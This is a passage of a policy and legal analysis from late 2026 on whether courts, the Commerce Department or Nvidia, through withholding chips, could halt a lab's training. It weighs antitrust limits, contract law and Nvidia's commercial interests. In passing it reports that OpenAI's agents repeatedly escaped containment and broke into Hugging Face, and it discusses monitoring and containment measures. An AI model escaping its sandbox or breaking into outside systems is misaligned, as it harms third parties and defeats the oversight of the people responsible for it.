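No American agency has clear power to order a lab to stop training, and neither does the European Commission. Congress could create that power, in a narrower form than the Sanders-Casar bill or as part of a licensing law.

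A court could already order a lab to close if the right plaintiff brought the right case. The evidence would have to concern that lab's future conduct. An example would be logs that tied several break-ins to its training runs, together with proof that its repairs kept failing. A state attorney general could reasonably start with OpenAI's record up to September. OpenAI's best defence would be the containment measures it announced in November, because a judge deciding on an injunction gives more weight to the risk of future escapes than to past ones.

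The Commerce Department could act faster and keep its evidence secret. Its legal case for stopping a training run would be weak, but a weak case was enough in June, when Anthropic complied before a customer went to court. In practice, the fastest way to stop a lab therefore depends on an administration that has said publicly that it sees no reason to pause.

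## Whether Nvidia could stop a lab by withholding chips

A supplier doesn't need a statute or a court order to stop selling. On 14 October 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Huang in London whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. He answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes," according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried.

Huang immediately qualified this, saying Nvidia would talk to the customer first. He said Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies and "there's a limit to the judgment we apply" to how they use its general-purpose chips. He also thought the current level of worry about AI was unwarranted. OpenAI had restarted its most advanced training only two weeks earlier, after its agents' latest escape, so he evidently didn't count OpenAI as the irresponsible customer in the question.

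The remark still addresses a weakness in what Huang told Klein, which left the lab to judge whether it could contain its models. Nvidia would now make that judgement, so a lab couldn't keep getting chips by denying the problem. But withholding chips is a weaker remedy than a shutdown, because the lab could keep using the chips it already has.

### How a supply cut would work

The labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so Nvidia often has no direct sale to refuse. It would have to withhold chips from the cloud company, or sell them on condition that a particular lab doesn't use them. Nvidia has the leverage to try this because its chips are scarce. Huang said in London that demand would exceed supply for years, and a cloud company that ignored Nvidia's wishes might worry that its orders would be delayed.

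If Nvidia withheld chips, a lab waiting for new machines would notice quickly. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, into production in about a month. The lab would also go without the further generations Nvidia plans for 2027 and 2028.

The chips already in data centres would keep running, though. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and a lab can keep using the software it has. Nvidia could refuse repairs and replacements, but that would take years to do much damage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of those chips in a year at that rate.

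Suppose two labs each have 100 units of computing and normally double it every year. If Nvidia cuts one off and that lab's chips fail at that 9% rate, it will have 91 units after a year and 83 after two, while its rival will have 200 and then 400. If other chipmakers had been supplying half of the lab's new chips and continued to do so, it would still grow, to about 141 units after the first year. It could also rent already-installed Nvidia chips by outbidding a cloud company's other tenants, unless Nvidia persuaded the cloud company to refuse.

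Cutting off a lab's chip supply would delay its next, larger model much more than its present experiments. The July test involved roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI could have run on computers it already had. Christiano wants the labs to pause their search for better methods, but a chip embargo wouldn't stop that search. It might even encourage it, since a lab that can't get more chips has more reason to look for better ways to use the ones it has.

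### Which labs need Nvidia

The labs don't publish what share of their computing runs on Nvidia chips, but the supply deals they announce give a rough idea. The figures below date from late 2025 and are mostly for planned capacity, which the companies measure in gigawatts (GW) of electricity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Lab | Nvidia chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
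| Google DeepMind | Not needed to train its Gemini models | Google's own chips, called TPUs |
| Anthropic | Up to 1 GW, through Microsoft | Up to one million Google TPUs, and more than one million of Amazon's Trainium chips |
| OpenAI | At least 10 GW, under a non-binding plan | 6 GW from AMD and 10 GW of its own design, made with Broadcom |
| xAI | Nearly all of its Colossus data centres | Little |

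Nvidia therefore has the most power over xAI and almost none over Google DeepMind. Anthropic would lose some capacity but could continue on two other kinds of chip. OpenAI built its business on Nvidia chips, and AMD and Broadcom were not due to begin deliveries until the second half of 2026, so losing Nvidia's supply this year would hurt OpenAI far more than losing it in 2029.

Switching to another chipmaker is also slow, because engineers have to adapt their software and the other chipmakers have their own queues. But a lab that expected a cutoff could prepare, and Huang's promise to talk first would give it some warning. A threat from Nvidia might also push every other lab to depend less on its chips, so Nvidia could probably use this power effectively only once or twice.

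### The approved-buyer list in Asia

Nvidia already turns customers away. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers who build unsafe*, reports that the company built a list of approved buyers across Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025. Under the tighter vetting, more than half of its previous customers in the region were no longer cleared to buy.

This is good evidence that Nvidia can select customers on a large scale and bear the lost sales, but much weaker evidence that it could judge a lab's safety. The vetting was presumably meant to keep chips from reaching China in breach of US export controls, which would have required checking who the buyers were and where the chips ended up. To judge a frontier lab, Nvidia would have to know how the lab isolates its agents and how often they escape, and labs have been slow to share that information even with their victims.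 Nvidia would also find it harder to refuse OpenAI than a reseller in Malaysia.

### What the law might prevent

Contract law would slow a cutoff. Nvidia can generally decline a new order, but if it has already promised to deliver, it needs a contract term that lets it stop. Without one, the buyer can usually buy substitutes elsewhere and claim the extra cost from Nvidia. Nvidia could easily afford the damages, but a cloud company with billions of dollars' worth of chips on order would sue.

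The US Supreme Court held in 1919 that competition law lets a manufacturer acting alone choose whom it deals with, so long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. That exception matters for Nvidia because it dominates the market. Nvidia also competes with some of its customers. Google and Amazon make rival chips, OpenAI is designing one, and Nvidia publishes its own AI models. A lab that lost its supply could argue that Nvidia was using safety as a pretext to punish it for buying elsewhere.

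The US Justice Department has been investigating how Nvidia sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, since the Biden administration, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. France also has a competition investigation into the company. Neither investigation stops Nvidia from refusing a dangerous customer, but its lawyers would probably advise it to have good evidence first.

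European law is stricter. In 1978 the European Court of Justice held that United Brands, a dominant banana supplier, could not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders were ordinary. In a later case closer to Huang's idea, the nail gun maker Hilti defended its efforts to keep other companies' nails out of its tools by saying those nails were dangerous. A European court answered in 1991 that it is not a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous when authorities exist to enforce safety laws. Hilti was excluding direct competitors, so Nvidia would have a better defense for cutting off a lab that is mainly a customer. But the court's reasoning is still an obstacle to a chipmaker acting as a safety regulator.

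Nvidia can legally stop selling chips to a lab on its own, but the effect would be fairly weak. It would be much stronger if AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom also refused to supply the lab. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a boycott, which is far riskier under the Sherman Act than one company's refusal. Google's own AI lab also competes with OpenAI, so Google would be helping to shut off a rival. Nvidia would probably then need the kind of antitrust relief that Huang found strange when the labs asked for it.

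### What Nvidia stands to gain and lose

Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Faster AI development requires more of its products, so Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face but does not own it yet. Huang announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), 20 days before Klein asked him about the break-in at Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the purchase still needs regulatory clearance. Justice Department officials want to know whether it would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI. Huang promised that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia chips to build on the platform or deploy through it.

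As the future owner of Hugging Face, Nvidia has a reason to oppose rules that would burden open models. More than 200,000 companies use the platform to find and adapt AI models, many of them open-weight. If those models spread, Nvidia gains thousands of smaller customers and relies less on a few labs that are designing their own chips. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so Nvidia also has a good reason to want better containment.

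Safety could become a business for Nvidia. Dina reports that the company is building a team to vet agents before customers deploy them, because it thinks a lack of trust is slowing their adoption. Monitoring also requires chips, and OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing a job requires.

In London, Huang called for faster work on containment and monitoring, then added, "AI is that monitor. So we should accelerate AI technology." The call for faster work is sensible, but the conclusion is too broad, because a lab can improve its monitors without making the agents they watch more capable. Nvidia also has a financial interest in that conclusion, since accelerating AI in general would sell more of its chips.

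Nvidia has pledged $250 million worth of computing time over five years for British research on AI safety. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and other institutions will study safeguards and ways to control agents. The pledge is a substantial gift to academics who can't otherwise afford to test large models. But it equals about 0.4% of Nvidia's profit in one quarter, so it is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

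### Whether these interests discredit Huang

The objection to Huang is that he sells the chips, so he will find reasons to keep building. His interest doesn't refute his argument where other people can check it. For example, whether engineers can isolate a sandbox doesn't depend on who profits from the answer. The labs have interests too, since a slowdown for everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead.

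But some of what Huang said requires trust in his judgement. Nobody can check his estimate of a 0% chance of catastrophe, and his promise to cut off an unsafe customer depends entirely on what he would consider unsafe. His interest in selling chips could bias both judgements. A chip seller would probably say the danger is exaggerated whether or not it is, so his saying so is weak evidence.

His defenders can also point out that closing a lab would cost Nvidia sales, though how much depends on how many labs close. Huang put the frontier labs at 25% to 30% of the demand Nvidia serves. If that share also holds for data-centre revenue, they bring in roughly $27 billion to $32 billion a quarter. Divided equally among the five or six labs he counted, that is $4.5 billion to $6.5 billion each. Nvidia's total revenue grew by $19.6 billion in the last quarter, so losing an average lab would offset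 at most about a third of that growth.

While chips are scarce, Nvidia might not lose even that much, because another buyer would take the lab's share. So Huang could afford to keep his promise about a single customer. Closing every frontier lab would be much harder to afford, and would also threaten Nvidia's investments in the labs, including up to $10 billion it agreed in 2025 to put into Anthropic. However, Huang didn't expect any lab to meet his condition for closing, so he could make the statement to Klein without expecting to lose a customer.

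### After the resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November, four weeks after the London interview, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. Nvidia told investors that day that it expected its "customer commitments" to continue without interruption. On the earnings call five days later, Kress said that the company's commitment to customers would not change. Companies routinely say this when a chief executive leaves, so neither statement shows that Nvidia had decided to supply every customer no matter what the customer did.

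The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said on the same call that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it seems to have changed its mind within a week. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that the board had reinstated him on 23 November and that he had resumed the job on 1 December. If the report is correct, Huang is again able to keep his promise.

Since October, Nvidia doesn't appear to have repeated the promise, withdrawn it or made it a policy. Huang gave it as a personal answer to an interviewer's question, and for almost three weeks the company had a different chief executive who had made no such promise. A term in Nvidia's sales contracts would be much more durable. It could require labs to report escapes within a fixed time and admit an outside auditor, and let Nvidia suspend deliveries to any lab that refused. Nvidia would have to apply the term to every lab, including those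 it has invested in, to persuade the Justice Department that its purpose was safety.
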